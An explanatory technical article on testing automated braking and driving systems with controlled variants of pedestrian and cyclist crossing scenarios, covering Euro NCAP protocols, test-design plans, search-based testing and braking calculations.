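# Testing automated driving with many variants of one pedestrian or cyclist crash scenario

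## What the test varies and what it holds fixed

A vehicle that brakes by itself has to detect pedestrians and cyclists in time. One way to test this is to stage the same dangerous situation repeatedly with small changes. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 50 km/h while an adult walks out at 5 km/h from the kerb on the car's nearside (the side next to the pavement), timed so that the car will hit the adult unless it brakes. In the first run, the car stops before reaching the adult. The testers repeat the run with the adult moving at 8 km/h, then with the adult in a dark coat, then at night under streetlights.

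The first run is the baseline and the later runs are its variants. If the car stops in the baseline, it may brake for more or less anybody who steps out, or only for a person moving at that pace, in those clothes, in good daylight. The variants help testers distinguish between these explanations. If the car stops about equally well every time, its first success did not depend on that particular speed, clothing or light. If it stops in three runs and hits the adult (in practice a soft dummy) in the fourth, the testers can start by investigating the one property they changed from the baseline in that run.

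Most of the public detail on such tests concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB), which assists a human driver by braking only when it detects a likely collision. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task itself within stated conditions. Because an ADS controls the car's speed throughout, it can slow down for somebody standing at the kerb well before a collision is likely, whereas AEB mostly acts at the last moment, when the driver may be about to brake anyway. The pedestrian and cyclist track tests run by Euro NCAP, the European consumer body that gives new cars safety star ratings, are AEB tests, so a good result in them is only indirect evidence about a car that drives itself. Euro NCAP's strategy paper, *Vision 2030*, aims to help buyers tell assisted from automated driving, and leaves open whether the grading of assisted driving could extend to automated driving.

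### From sensor to brake

After the adult takes a first step, the car has to complete several operations before it brakes. A camera records shape, colour and contrast. Radar measures distance and closing speed from the echo of radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Software then has to detect that something is there, classify it as a pedestrian and not a signpost, and track it from moment to moment to get its speed and direction. The software uses this track to predict where the pedestrian will be a second or so later. A decision rule compares the prediction with the car's own path, and the car brakes if a collision looks likely enough.

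Light affects the first stage, sensing, and mainly through the camera, since radar and lidar supply their own illumination. Clothing and body shape matter for sensing, detection and classification. Walking speed matters mostly later, for tracking, prediction and the decision to brake. Palao, Schram and colleagues group their test variations similarly in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. They put the target's speed, acceleration, starting position and heading under "decision and control", and its appearance, the light, the weather and roadside clutter under "perception".

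Variations that test sensing cannot always be separated from those that test prediction. *The Development of a Consumer Test Procedure for Pedestrian Sensitive AEB* (Grover, Avery and Knight, 2015) reports the preliminary trials behind Europe's first pedestrian tests. None of the cars in those trials reacted to a walking adult dummy when driven at 10 km/h. A car that slow is already close when the dummy sets off, and the dummy was then outside the sensors' field of view. It came back into view with very little time left. A faster walker makes this worse, so changing the walker's speed can also affect sensing. Conversely, if a dark coat delays detection by a few tenths of a second, the software has less movement to predict from, and the testers see late braking.

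Prediction also accounts for much of the difference between cars. Grover and colleagues explain that people on foot can stop or turn within a step, so most AEB systems of that time did not brake until the pedestrian was in the car's path or nearly there. Braking sooner risks false activation, which is braking when no collision is likely. The two extremes in their tests were a Mini with a single camera, which mainly reduced the speed of impact, and a Lexus with radar, a stereo camera and infra-red sensors, which avoided the dummy in almost every test. They attribute the Lexus result to path prediction, which let the car brake shortly before the dummy entered its path. The exception was the test in which a child dummy came out from behind parked cars, which hid it for much of the time the prediction needed.

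### The dummies and the standard scenarios

The target in a track test has to produce realistic readings on several kinds of sensor and withstand being run over. It rides on a low platform that passes under the car. Engineers put metal plates or shavings inside foam targets, such as the cyclist, so that they reflect radar realistically, as one engineer explained in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*.

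Early runs of one pedestrian dummy gave different results at two test sites, and Grover and colleagues suspected that contrast with the background was the cause. For a Mercedes E-Class, the dummy's radar echo was stronger than a real person's, which lowered the software's confidence that it had found a pedestrian. Workshops with manufacturers in 2014 settled on adjusted internal parts, blue trousers, a black top and black hair, because those colours worked best against a variety of backgrounds. Even the baseline pedestrian therefore wears clothes that engineers chose with sensors in mind. The current adult and child dummies also have moving limbs, which matters for radar that detects the motion of arms and legs.

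Two measurements fix where and when the collision would happen. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and path. A car at 50 km/h that is 28 metres from the impact point has a TTC of about two seconds. Impact location is the point across the car's width where the target would be struck if the car did not brake, from 0% at the nearside edge to 100% at the far edge. It affects how long the target is in front of the car before impact. On a car 1.8 metres wide, the 25% point is 45 centimetres from the nearside edge. An adult coming from that side at 5 km/h reaches it in a third of a second but takes nearly a full second to reach the 75% point. A system that waits until the pedestrian is in the path therefore has about three times as long to brake at 75% as at 25%.

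The crossing scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) combine car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h with several impact locations:

| Scenario | Target speed | Impact locations | Light in the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult from the nearside, walking | 5 km/h | 10% to 90% | Day and night |
| Adult from the farside, running | 8 km/h | 10% to 90% | Day and night |
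| Child from behind parked cars, nearside | 5 km/h | 25% to 75% | Day and night |
| Cyclist from the nearside | 15 km/h | 10% to 90% | Day |
| Cyclist from the nearside, behind an obstruction | 10 km/h | 10% to 90% | Day |
| Cyclist from the farside | 20 km/h | 10% to 90% | Day |

### Keeping the rest still

The reliability of a comparison between baseline and variant depends on how well testers control everything else. Euro NCAP allows the pedestrian dummy to deviate from its set speed by no more than 0.2 km/h, and from its line across the road by no more than five centimetres. The difference between walking at 5 km/h and at 8 km/h is fifteen times that speed tolerance, so accidental differences between runs should not obscure the deliberate one. The track has to be dry, with good grip. Daytime tests need more than 2,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), without strong shadows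 and without driving towards or away from direct sun. Testers clear the surroundings of any object that might disturb the sensors, unless the scenario calls for it, and nothing in the background may have an outline that resembles the target.

Changing one condition can force a change in another, however. Euro NCAP's technical bulletin *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes the faster walker from the opening example. (A robustness layer is Euro NCAP's term for a defined variation added to a standard test.) The dummy starts four metres from the car's centreline in both versions, and the intended impact location stays at 25%, so the testers have to change the timing. Ignoring the dummy's brief acceleration, four metres take 2.9 seconds at 5 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 8 km/h. A car at 50 km/h is therefore about 40 metres away when the slow walker sets off and about 25 metres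 away when the fast one does. With the faster walker, the sensors also have about a second less to detect the movement. Keeping the time constant instead would require a longer walk from a different starting point. Testers have to choose whether to fix the starting point or the walking time, and they should state their choice.

Euro NCAP concedes that track tests take place under very idealised conditions, so it wants more variation in lighting, target appearance and nearby objects. Real streets have parked vans, wet patches and pedestrians in front of other pedestrians. An uncluttered track makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause, but a success there covers fewer of the conditions a car will meet on real streets.

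### Why fixed test points fell short

The first European pedestrian tests used few scenarios because about three quarters of serious pedestrian crashes in Europe fitted one of three patterns: a person walking from the nearside in plain view, a person running from the farside, or a person coming out from behind a parked vehicle. In the vast majority, the car was travelling at 60 km/h or less. Grover and colleagues found these patterns by grouping similar collisions in British crash records and comparing the result with figures from partners abroad. The patterns became three test scenarios for Euro NCAP's 2016 ratings.

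The designers first tried a child test that combined all the hard options: a hidden child ran at 8 km/h towards an impact location of 25%. The best car slowed by only about 5 km/h. A test in which hardly any car can do well gives manufacturers little to aim for, so the designers spread the difficulties across the tests. The child stayed hidden but moved more slowly, towards the middle of the car. The nearside adult walked in plain view, with impact locations towards the car's edges, and the farside adult ran. This was sensible for a rating scheme but poor for finding out what a car is sensitive to, because the two adult tests differed in direction, speed and impact location all at once, and nobody could trace a worse score in one of them to any single cause.

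The track tests left out darkness, despite a strong case for including it. In the British data, two groups of crashes, mostly in the dark, made up 21% of the casualties and 42% of the deaths. But a night test needs tightly controlled light, street lighting differs from region to region, and nobody knew whether a dummy designed for daylight resembled a person at night. Grover and colleagues proposed extra points for manufacturers who confirmed that their systems still worked in low light, and deferred track tests in darkness to a possible update in 2018.

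Another weakness of fixed points is that manufacturers know them in advance. Adriano Palao, the Euro NCAP manager who led the 2026 robustness paper, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to perform well in the tests rather than in real-world situations, while others had consistently designed for the road. He said his team had tried shifting the car slightly to one side, or parking another car next to the target, and found that such changes had a "tremendous effect".

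Palao and colleagues took the farside adult scenario and added, among other things, a parked car, traffic cones, a cyclist who partly hid the pedestrian, a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress. Some cars with high baseline scores lost much of their braking performance, and for certain cars minor clutter such as the cones was enough to cause this. Widening only the range of speeds and impact locations did less harm until the time available became very short. The work was early and qualitative, gave an overview of four cars and named no companies. It is stronger evidence that some systems work only in narrow conditions than that manufacturers tuned them to the test. A manufacturer may have deliberately fitted its software to the bare track, or its engineers may have developed the car on bare tracks because repeatable tests take place there, with no thought of gaming the score. Outside observers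 cannot distinguish the two cases, and the danger to a pedestrian is the same in both.

### Robustness as consistency

Palao and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a property of a system's behaviour across a range of conditions, whereas older tests measured performance at single points. A system is robust if its performance stays similar across a stated range of variants. The claim applies only to that range, so evidence that a car brakes equally well for people moving at 3, 5 and 8 km/h doesn't establish how it would respond to a runner at 12 km/h. A car that never brakes is also consistent, which is why Euro NCAP gives credit for robustness only where a car has earned at least half the points in the standard range. Palao and colleagues accept some loss of performance as conditions get harder, but they worry about small, realistic changes that produce a large drop.

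Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate attack, in which someone designs an input to make the software fail. For example, a printed pattern can stop a camera system from classifying its wearer as a person. This kind of robustness needs separate tests, because the walking speeds, coats and light levels in a tester's variants come from ordinary streets, whereas an attacker searches for a pattern that defeats a particular system. A car could pass every variant on the tester's list and still fail against such a pattern.

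## Generating variants from one crash scenario

To create variants that could occur on an ordinary street, testers start with a baseline scenario taken from crash statistics or the reconstruction of a single crash. They list the properties to vary, set a realistic range for each and fix everything else. Then they generate combinations of values, discard those that could not occur and run the rest. A poor choice at any step limits what the tests can reveal. For instance, if no variant puts someone in a dark coat on a dark street, the tests will miss a weakness that appears only when the two occur together.

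### Choosing the baseline and its ranges

VERDAS, a Swedish research project that supplied Euro NCAP with proposals for its robustness layers, is a recent example of drawing scenarios from crash data. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues compared three main sources: a German study of injury crashes (GIDAS), claims to a Swedish insurer, and Sweden's official database of fatal crashes. The most common pattern was the straight crossing, in which the car drives straight on while the pedestrian walks straight across its path. It accounted for 52% of pedestrian crashes in the German data, 53% in the insurance data, and between 63% and 82% of deaths, depending on the source and the weighting.

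The weighting matters because GIDAS contains too many straight crossings and too few reversing crashes. Straight crossings made up 69% of the raw German sample, but 52% after the researchers weighted it to match all police-reported crashes in Germany.

However, a single baseline covers much less than half of all crashes. Pedestrians who came from the right in plain view made up a third of the German straight crossings, or roughly a sixth of all German pedestrian crashes. Changing the pedestrian's coat or the lighting does not make that baseline cover other types of crash, such as those with a reversing car.

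The split between daylight and darkness depends heavily on the source:

| Straight-crossing crashes | Number | Daylight | Night, dusk or dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| German injury crashes, 2003–2022 | 1,017 | 72% | 28% |
| Swedish insurance claims, 2019–2024 | 275 | 48% | 42% |
| Swedish fatal crashes, 2009–2016 | 79 | 43% | 57% |

The light is unknown in the remaining insurance cases. The sources differ in country, period and severity, so the table does not show what causes the gap. Test designers who want to represent German injury crashes would set most of their variants in daylight, while those who want to represent Swedish deaths would set more than half in darkness or half-light.

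Crash data also record some details but not others. Petersson and colleagues tabulated speed limits, the pedestrian's direction, obstructions and two broad classes of light, but not illuminance in lux, clothing or body size. Testers need other evidence to set ranges for those three.

Car speed is better documented. In 471 reconstructed German crashes, the cars averaged 37 km/h two seconds before impact when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left (the pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h). One standard deviation either side of these means gives ranges of about 23 to 52 km/h and 28 to 60 km/h, both within Euro NCAP's test speeds. At a Norwegian crossing with a 50 km/h limit, roadside sensors recorded a mean speed of 24 km/h for all passing cars. Ranges taken from ordinary traffic could therefore leave out many of the speeds cars travel at just before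 hitting a pedestrian.

A tester who uses one reconstructed crash as the baseline has to remove any last-moment reaction by the driver and use the car's speed from before it. When the pedestrian came from the right, the average car slowed from 37 to 33 km/h in the last second, so some drivers were already braking. These figures also describe mostly human drivers, and an ADS might approach the same crossing more slowly.

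Individual crashes can suggest properties to vary that statistics leave out. In almost every case they examined, Petersson and colleagues found posts beside the road, usually several. In around half of the cases, something wholly or partly hid the pedestrian just before the crash. These cases are a good source of ideas for variants, but because they were not chosen to be representative, they are a poor guide to how often each variant should appear.

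### From a sentence to exact values

Engineers describe scenarios at the three levels of detail defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "an adult steps out from the nearside kerb in front of a car on a straight road". A logical scenario gives a range for each property, such as a pedestrian speed of 3 to 12 km/h, a car speed of 10 to 60 km/h and an impact location of 10% to 90%. A concrete scenario gives a single value for each property, such as 8 km/h, 50 km/h and 25%. Only a concrete scenario can become a test, and it still needs a statement of the expected behaviour, such as stopping before the target.

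A more detailed scenario can still contain unrealistic numbers. *SceML* (2021) illustrates the three levels with a bicycle that crosses in front of a turning car. Its logical scenario gives the bicycle a speed of 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, or about 3 to 4 km/h, which is slower than most people walk. That range is good enough to illustrate the notation, but a test that used it would leave out nearly all cyclists.

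A logical scenario can also include probabilities, which make common values appear more often in the sample, and conditions, which exclude contradictory combinations. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) sets such conditions for a simulated AEB system. Without fog, visibility had to be 300 metres, the maximum, and with one grade of fog it had to be between 10 and 100 metres. The pedestrian's permitted starting positions depended on whether the road was straight, curved or sloping. The researchers counted 11,242 combinations of weather and road settings. Running each once, without varying any speeds, would take more than nine days at their average of 1.2 minutes per simulation.

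### Keeping the collision in place

Changing a speed moves the collision unless the testers change something else as well. Suppose the car is *D* metres from the impact point and travels at speed *V*. The pedestrian waits for *w* seconds and then walks *d* metres at speed *v*. They meet if

*D* / *V* = *w* + *d* / *v*.

In the earlier example, the car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h and the pedestrian walks four metres at 5 km/h without waiting, so both reach the impact point after 2.88 seconds. If only the walking speed changes, to 8 km/h, the pedestrian gets there after 1.8 seconds, while the car is still 15 metres away, and walks another 2.4 metres before the car arrives. If the intended impact location was 25% on a car 1.8 metres wide, the pedestrian is by then about a metre clear of the far edge, so even a car with no AEB would pass this variant.

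The two simple repairs are to make the pedestrian wait 1.08 seconds longer, which keeps the starting point, or start 2.4 metres further back, which keeps the walking time. Changing the car's speed requires the same kind of adjustment. At 30 km/h, the car in the original example would have to start 24 metres from the impact point instead of 40.

Software can do this arithmetic for hundreds of variants. MathWorks' *Generate Scenario Variants for Testing AEB Pedestrian Systems*, a worked example from the company behind the MATLAB engineering software, proceeds roughly as follows:

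1. Load a baseline (the "seed") in which the car hits the target if nobody brakes.
2. Find the first collision and where it occurs on the car and the target.
3. Enter a new speed, new dimensions or both, and either keep the old collision point or set a new one. The collision point is a fraction from 0 to 1 across the car's front.
4. Choose what the program may adjust to bring about that collision: a waiting time, the time at which a road user enters the scenario, or the starting position.
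5. Generate the variant, replay it without braking to check the collision, and export it for testing.

The method assumes that the car and target meet at right angles, and it handles only one target at a time. It adjusts a starting position by moving the road user back in a straight line, so both the car and the target must start on a straight road. MathWorks' *Automate Testing for Scenario Variants of AEB System* also requires the car in the seed scenario to travel at constant speed, though cars in reconstructed crashes often don't.

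In that second example, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, and nine car speeds are combined with four collision points to produce 36 variants. A simulated AEB system passed all of them. The result illustrates the procedure but is little evidence of how cars on sale would perform, because the system is a demonstration model and the road users are simple boxes. Because the boxes have no clothing, the simulation also cannot test whether clothing matters.

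An ADS can make the calculation wrong because it may slow down before the planned conflict. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports this from track tests of the company's driverless system. In Euro NCAP's hidden-child scenario, the vehicle detected the dummy before the parked cars hid it, and slowed early. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a nearby junction. To create the intended conflict, the team added two more parked vehicles, blocked the view underneath them and deleted the junction from the vehicle's map. Waymo reports that the vehicle avoided the dummy in every run.

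Schnelle and colleagues suggest using the vehicle's own planned path to decide when the dummy should move. This would make the timing repeatable, but an outside tester would need the manufacturer's data. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes. The distinction is useful here because testers can set the pedestrian's speed and starting point, but the trajectory of an ADS is part of the result. If the ADS slows early and no conflict occurs, testers should record that as successful anticipation, not as evidence about emergency braking.

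### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose the testers settle on five walking speeds, six outfits, four body forms and five lighting conditions, with the baseline value included in each list. Multiplying the four numbers gives 600 possible tests. The lists contain 149 different pairs of values, such as "dark coat, unlit road", and 490 different triples, such as "dark coat, unlit road, 8 km/h". Three common plans cover very different shares of them:

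| Plan | Tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one property at a time | 17 | 54 of 149 | 52 of 490 |
| Cover every pair of values | 30 | 149 of 149 | at most 120 of 490 |
| Run every combination | 600 | 149 of 149 | 490 of 490 |

Changing one property at a time takes one baseline test and 16 variants: four other speeds, five other outfits, three other body forms and four other lighting conditions. The results are easy to interpret because each variant differs from the baseline in only one property. But the tests never combine a new outfit with new lighting. A car that detects a person in a dark coat by day and in a pale jacket at night, and misses only a person in a dark coat at night, passes all 17 tests. This failure is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another, and changing one property at a time cannot reveal interactions.

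Covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because each of the six outfits must appear in each of the five lighting conditions. Thirty are also enough, because 25 tests can cover every pair for five of the outfits, and five more can combine the sixth with every speed, body form and lighting condition. The dark coat now appears on the unlit road, but perhaps only once, and perhaps on a large adult who walks slowly and gives the car plenty of time. The plan may therefore miss a failure that occurs only with a fast walker in a dark coat at night. Failures are also harder to explain, because a variant can differ from the baseline in all four properties and testers need extra runs to find out which ones matter.

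Running all 600 combinations reveals any interaction among the listed values, if testers run each combination often enough to rule out chance. It still skips the values in between. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes the criticism that a regular grid takes a lot of computing and can still miss scenarios more critical than those it includes. Menzel and colleagues mention two ways to choose the listed values well. One is to group values that should produce the same behaviour and test one from each group. The other is to test the limits of each range. They add that such methods do not establish how much coverage is enough.

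Testers should exclude impossible combinations before they build a plan that covers every pair. Each test contains six pairs, so deleting a test afterwards because one pair is impossible can leave the other five untested. For example, if one of the four body forms is an adult with a walking frame and three of the speeds are 8 km/h or more, testers would probably exclude that adult at those speeds, which removes 90 of the 600 combinations.

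When testers already suspect a particular interaction, a mixed plan may work better than any of the three. They could run all 30 combinations of outfit and light at the baseline speed and body form, then add the four other speeds and three other body forms one at a time. These 37 tests cover the most plausible interaction completely and keep most comparisons simple, but they don't show whether a child in dark clothes is harder to detect than an adult in the same clothes.

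### Sampling and searching

A speed can take any value within its range, so testers aren't limited to five. They can draw values at random, which avoids the gaps of a fixed grid, but a small random sample tends to bunch in some places and leave others empty. Latin hypercube sampling, a common space-filling method, spreads the tests more evenly. For 20 tests, it divides each range into 20 equal bands and draws one value from each, so car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h get one test in every 2.5 km/h band. This guarantees an even spread for each property separately, but high walking speeds might still be paired mostly with high car speeds by chance.

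Outfits have no natural order, so they have no bands or nearby values. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driving software with altered camera images, has to rank its image changes by the strength of their effect before its search can treat them as a scale. Clothing might need a similar ranking, for example by how much light the fabric reflects.

Search-based testing uses earlier results to choose the next tests. The software runs a first batch and scores each test by how close it came to failure, for instance by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. It keeps the tests that came closest, mixes their values, alters some of them slightly and runs the new batch. After many rounds, the tests concentrate on conditions the system handles badly.

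In an influential early study of this kind, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues searched for failures in a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position (two coordinates). Over 40 runs of 150 minutes each, their search did significantly better than random testing from the 30-minute mark onwards, and it found dangerous cases that the engineers' manual tests had missed. The search could not vary the light, because the simulator allowed automatic changes only to the car and the pedestrian.

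The group's 2018 study of AEB used machine learning to predict which regions of the range contained failures, and found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search. A scenario counted as critical only if the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still struck that pedestrian at over 30 km/h. This excluded collisions with pedestrians whom the camera never recognised, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of clothing or light.

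*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, an automated driving system that also runs on an experimental car in Estonia, on a simulated straight road with a crossing pedestrian. The tests varied the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. Each search ran for three hours and began with a Latin hypercube sample. A test counted as a failure if the car came within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

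The researchers had two simulators, a detailed one with simulated lidar and a faster one that gave the software the pedestrian's true position. Their method predicted, test by test, whether the fast simulator would reach the same verdict as the detailed one, and used the detailed one when in doubt. Averages over six searches were:

| Method | Tests | Failures confirmed in the detailed simulator |
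|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 663 | 17 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| Choice of simulator for each test | 410 | 247 |

The gain is large, but the results depend considerably on chance. With the detailed simulator alone, the six searches found between 32 and 150 failures. The combined method also missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

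About 60% of the tests in the combined search were failures, but this does not mean that the ADS fails for 60% of pedestrians, because the search kept returning to conditions in which the ADS had already done badly. Many of the 247 failures may also be near copies of one another. When testers want to know whether performance stays similar across variants, a search is most useful for challenging a good result. One confirmed failure within the stated range disproves the claim that the vehicle copes with the whole range, but finding no failures does not prove it, because the search may have run out of time or started in the wrong place. After finding a failure, testers can use it as the new baseline and change one property at a time until the vehicle succeeds again.

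## Changing the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist

Speed is one of the easiest properties to change on its own. Testers reprogram the platform, adjust the timing and send out the same dummy, in the same clothes, at 8 km/h instead of 5. Because the dummy looks the same, a worse result usually means that the software recognized the dummy but was slow to track it, mispredicted its path or braked too late.

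Speed has a smaller effect on recognition. People lean forward and lengthen their stride when they run, so software trained mainly on walkers may classify runners with less confidence. A dummy that swings its legs but stays upright reproduces only part of that change. Fast-moving limbs also blur more at night, when cameras use longer exposures. The rest of the body blurs very little, because a pedestrian on a collision course stays at nearly the same angle from the car and grows larger in the image.

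The tangent of that angle is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. From a car at 50 km/h, the angle is 6 degrees for a pedestrian at 5 km/h and 9 degrees for one at 8 km/h. From a car at 10 km/h, the angles for the same pedestrians are 27 and 39 degrees, and the angle for a cyclist at 20 km/h is 63 degrees. On the 10 km/h car, a sensor that covers 30 degrees either side of straight ahead would keep the 5 km/h pedestrian in view but not the 8 km/h pedestrian.

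Walking faster can make a pedestrian a little easier to distinguish from a stationary object on radar. From a car at 50 km/h, radar measures a closing speed about 0.5 km/h higher for a 5 km/h walker than for a post in the same place. For an 8 km/h walker, the difference is about 1.3 km/h.

### The last moment to brake

The four-metre walk to the car's centreline in Euro NCAP's nearside test takes longer once the dummy's acceleration is included. With an impact location of 25% on a car 1.8 metres wide, the dummy travels 3.55 metres before impact, the last 0.45 metres of them in the car's path. It accelerates over the first metre to reach 5 km/h, or over the first 1.5 metres to reach 8 km/h. With even acceleration, its time in motion is

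*t* = (*d* + *g*) / *v*,

where *d* is the whole distance to the impact point, *g* the acceleration distance and *v* the final speed in metres per second. This gives 3.3 seconds at 5 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 8 km/h.

The formula assumes that the walker accelerates within the four metres, as Euro NCAP's wording ("start to 50%-impact") implies. If the acceleration came before the four metres, both times would be about 0.7 seconds longer, and the faster walker would still walk for about a second less than the slower one.

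Now suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and can brake at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. It needs *V*² / 2*a*, or 10.7 metres, to stop. It covers that distance in 0.77 seconds at its original speed, so full braking has to begin at a TTC of 0.77 seconds or more. At that moment the dummy is still outside the car's path by

*x* = *vV* / 2*a* − 0.45 metres.

The results for the two walking speeds are:

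| | Walker at 5 km/h | Walker at 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time in motion before impact | 3.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Time at full speed before impact | 1.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Car's distance from impact when the walker sets off | 45.5 m | 31.6 m |
| Walker's distance from the car's path when full braking must begin | 0.6 m | 1.3 m |
| The same, if the brakes take effect 0.2 s after the decision | 0.9 m | 1.7 m |

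The distances are to the dummy's hip, so a leading hand or foot is somewhat closer.

The faster walker makes the task harder because the software has less time to track the walker and must commit to braking while the walker is further away. It also has very little steady movement to measure, because the 8 km/h dummy reaches full speed only 0.15 seconds before full braking must begin. Software that averages speed over the previous half-second will therefore underestimate the dummy's speed.

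The calculation also explains why some cars avoid a pedestrian at one walking speed but hit one at another. For example, a car might begin full braking whenever a pedestrian comes within 0.6 metres of its path, and stop just in time for the 5 km/h walker. The 8 km/h walker covers the remaining distance in five eighths of the time, so the car has only five eighths of the braking distance it needs and hits the walker at 31 km/h. To stop in both cases, the car has to start braking the same amount of time before impact, which requires a good estimate of the walker's speed.

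### Why cars do not simply brake earlier

If the same car passes one metre from the kerb, the 5 km/h walker has already stepped into the road when full braking must begin, while the 8 km/h walker is still on the pavement. Many people who are about to stop at the kerb and let the car pass are also on the pavement at that moment. As Grover and colleagues pointed out, pedestrians can stop within a step. A car that brakes for everyone walking briskly towards the road will therefore often brake unnecessarily, which can startle the driver and risks a collision from behind.

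A pedestrian who slows down at the kerb may be about to wait or about to cross, so deceleration would give the software only an ambiguous clue. At a crossing in Stockholm, Petersson and colleagues found that pedestrians tended to slow down before the road whether or not they then gave way, though those who let a car pass slowed the most. Pedestrians also sped up again just before stepping out, unlike the dummy in a typical test, which accelerates once from standstill.

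A cyclist is further away than a walker when the car has to brake, but is less able to change course. For an impact at the middle of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a cyclist at 15 km/h is 2.3 metres outside the car's path at the last moment it can brake, and a cyclist at 20 km/h is 3.4 metres outside it, measured from the pedals. To stop short of the car, the cyclists would have to brake at about 3.7 and 4.6 m/s², which is hard braking on a bicycle, while the two walkers would need only about 1.6 and 2.0 m/s². Predicting that a cyclist will keep going is therefore more reliable than predicting the same of a walker, even though the prediction covers a longer distance.

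Test criteria can influence how carmakers balance late braking against false activation. Euro NCAP requires a dossier on false activations from manufacturers whose cars slow by more than 35 km/h, but the requirement is in its criteria for head-on tests between cars, not those for crossing pedestrians. A track test in which every pedestrian steps out does not reward a car for avoiding unnecessary braking. Testers who add faster walkers also need runs in which the dummy approaches at the same speed and stops at the kerb.

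An ADS can avoid part of this problem by slowing early, because the walker's distance at the last moment depends on the walker's speed multiplied by the car's. If the ADS slows from 50 to 31 km/h when somebody hurries towards the kerb, it can wait until an 8 km/h walker is 0.6 metres from its path, the same distance as for a 5 km/h walker and a car at 50 km/h. Slowing unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds, so it is reasonable for an ADS to slow even for people who turn out to be waiting at the kerb.

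### Euro NCAP's faster and slower targets

Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol raises the speed of crossing pedestrians by 3 km/h or lowers it by 2 km/h. For cyclists, the changes are 5 km/h up or 3 km/h down. The resulting speeds, in km/h, are:

| Scenario | Slower | Standard | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult from the nearside, walking | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Adult from the farside, running | 6 | 8 | 11 |
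| Child from behind parked cars | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cyclist from the nearside | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Cyclist from the nearside, behind an obstruction | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Cyclist from the farside | 17 | 20 | 25 |

Euro NCAP calls these variations small, but 3 km/h is 60% of the standard walking speed, while 5 km/h is only a quarter of the farside cyclist's speed. An early draft, which Palao and colleagues reproduce, limited crossing pedestrians to 5–8 km/h and cyclists to 10–20 km/h. The final version therefore goes further in both directions.

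The pass criteria differ for faster and slower targets. Euro NCAP grades each crossing test by impact speed, in colours from green to red. When the car starts at 60 km/h, green means that it avoids the target, yellow means an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything higher. With a slower target, the car must match or improve on its colour from the standard test. With a faster one, it passes with any colour except red. For example, a car that stops from 60 km/h for a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h must also stop for one walking at 3 km/h, but it can hit one moving at 8 km/h with an impact speed of 30 km/h and still pass.

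This is lenient, but it still requires the car to adapt somewhat to the walker's speed. With an impact location of 25%, a car travelling at 60 km/h just stops for the 5 km/h walker if it brakes fully when the walker is 0.8 metres from its path. If it began braking when the 8 km/h walker was at that same distance, it would hit the walker at 37 km/h, which is red. Staying out of the red requires full braking when the faster walker is about 1.1 metres from the car's path, and avoiding the collision requires it at 1.6 metres.

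For cars turning at a junction, Euro NCAP requires the same result or better even when the target moves faster. The stricter wording makes no practical difference because those tests have only two grades, green for avoiding the target and red for hitting it.

Braking in time is easier when the pedestrian or cyclist is slower, so there is good reason to accept no loss of performance at lower speeds. When a car travelling at 50 km/h must begin full braking, a pedestrian walking at 3 km/h is only 0.2 metres outside its path. However, a pedestrian moving that slowly gives the tracking software less movement to measure and could be mistaken for someone standing beside the road. A car that stops for a brisk walker but hits a slow one has a software fault, because it had more time to respond to the slow one and did not have to predict as far ahead.

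### Why equal outcomes are sometimes impossible

A worse result with a faster target does not necessarily mean the software is worse, because the vehicle may have had less time to react. In Euro NCAP's hidden-child scenario, the parked cars stand one metre from the side of the test vehicle. If the vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and the impact location is 50% of its width, the child travels 1.9 metres from emerging behind the parked cars to the point of impact. That takes 1.37 seconds at 5 km/h and 0.86 seconds at 8 km/h.

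Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and reaches full braking 0.3 seconds after the child emerges, whatever the child's speed. In the slower case, it then has 1.07 seconds left, more than the 0.77 it needs to stop, and it stops in time. In the faster case, it has only 0.56 seconds left and hits the child at about 26 km/h, even though the software recognises the child just as fast and the brakes work just as hard. To avoid the faster child, the car would have to reach full braking within a tenth of a second of the child's appearance, detect the child earlier through a gap between or beneath the parked cars, or drive more slowly past them.

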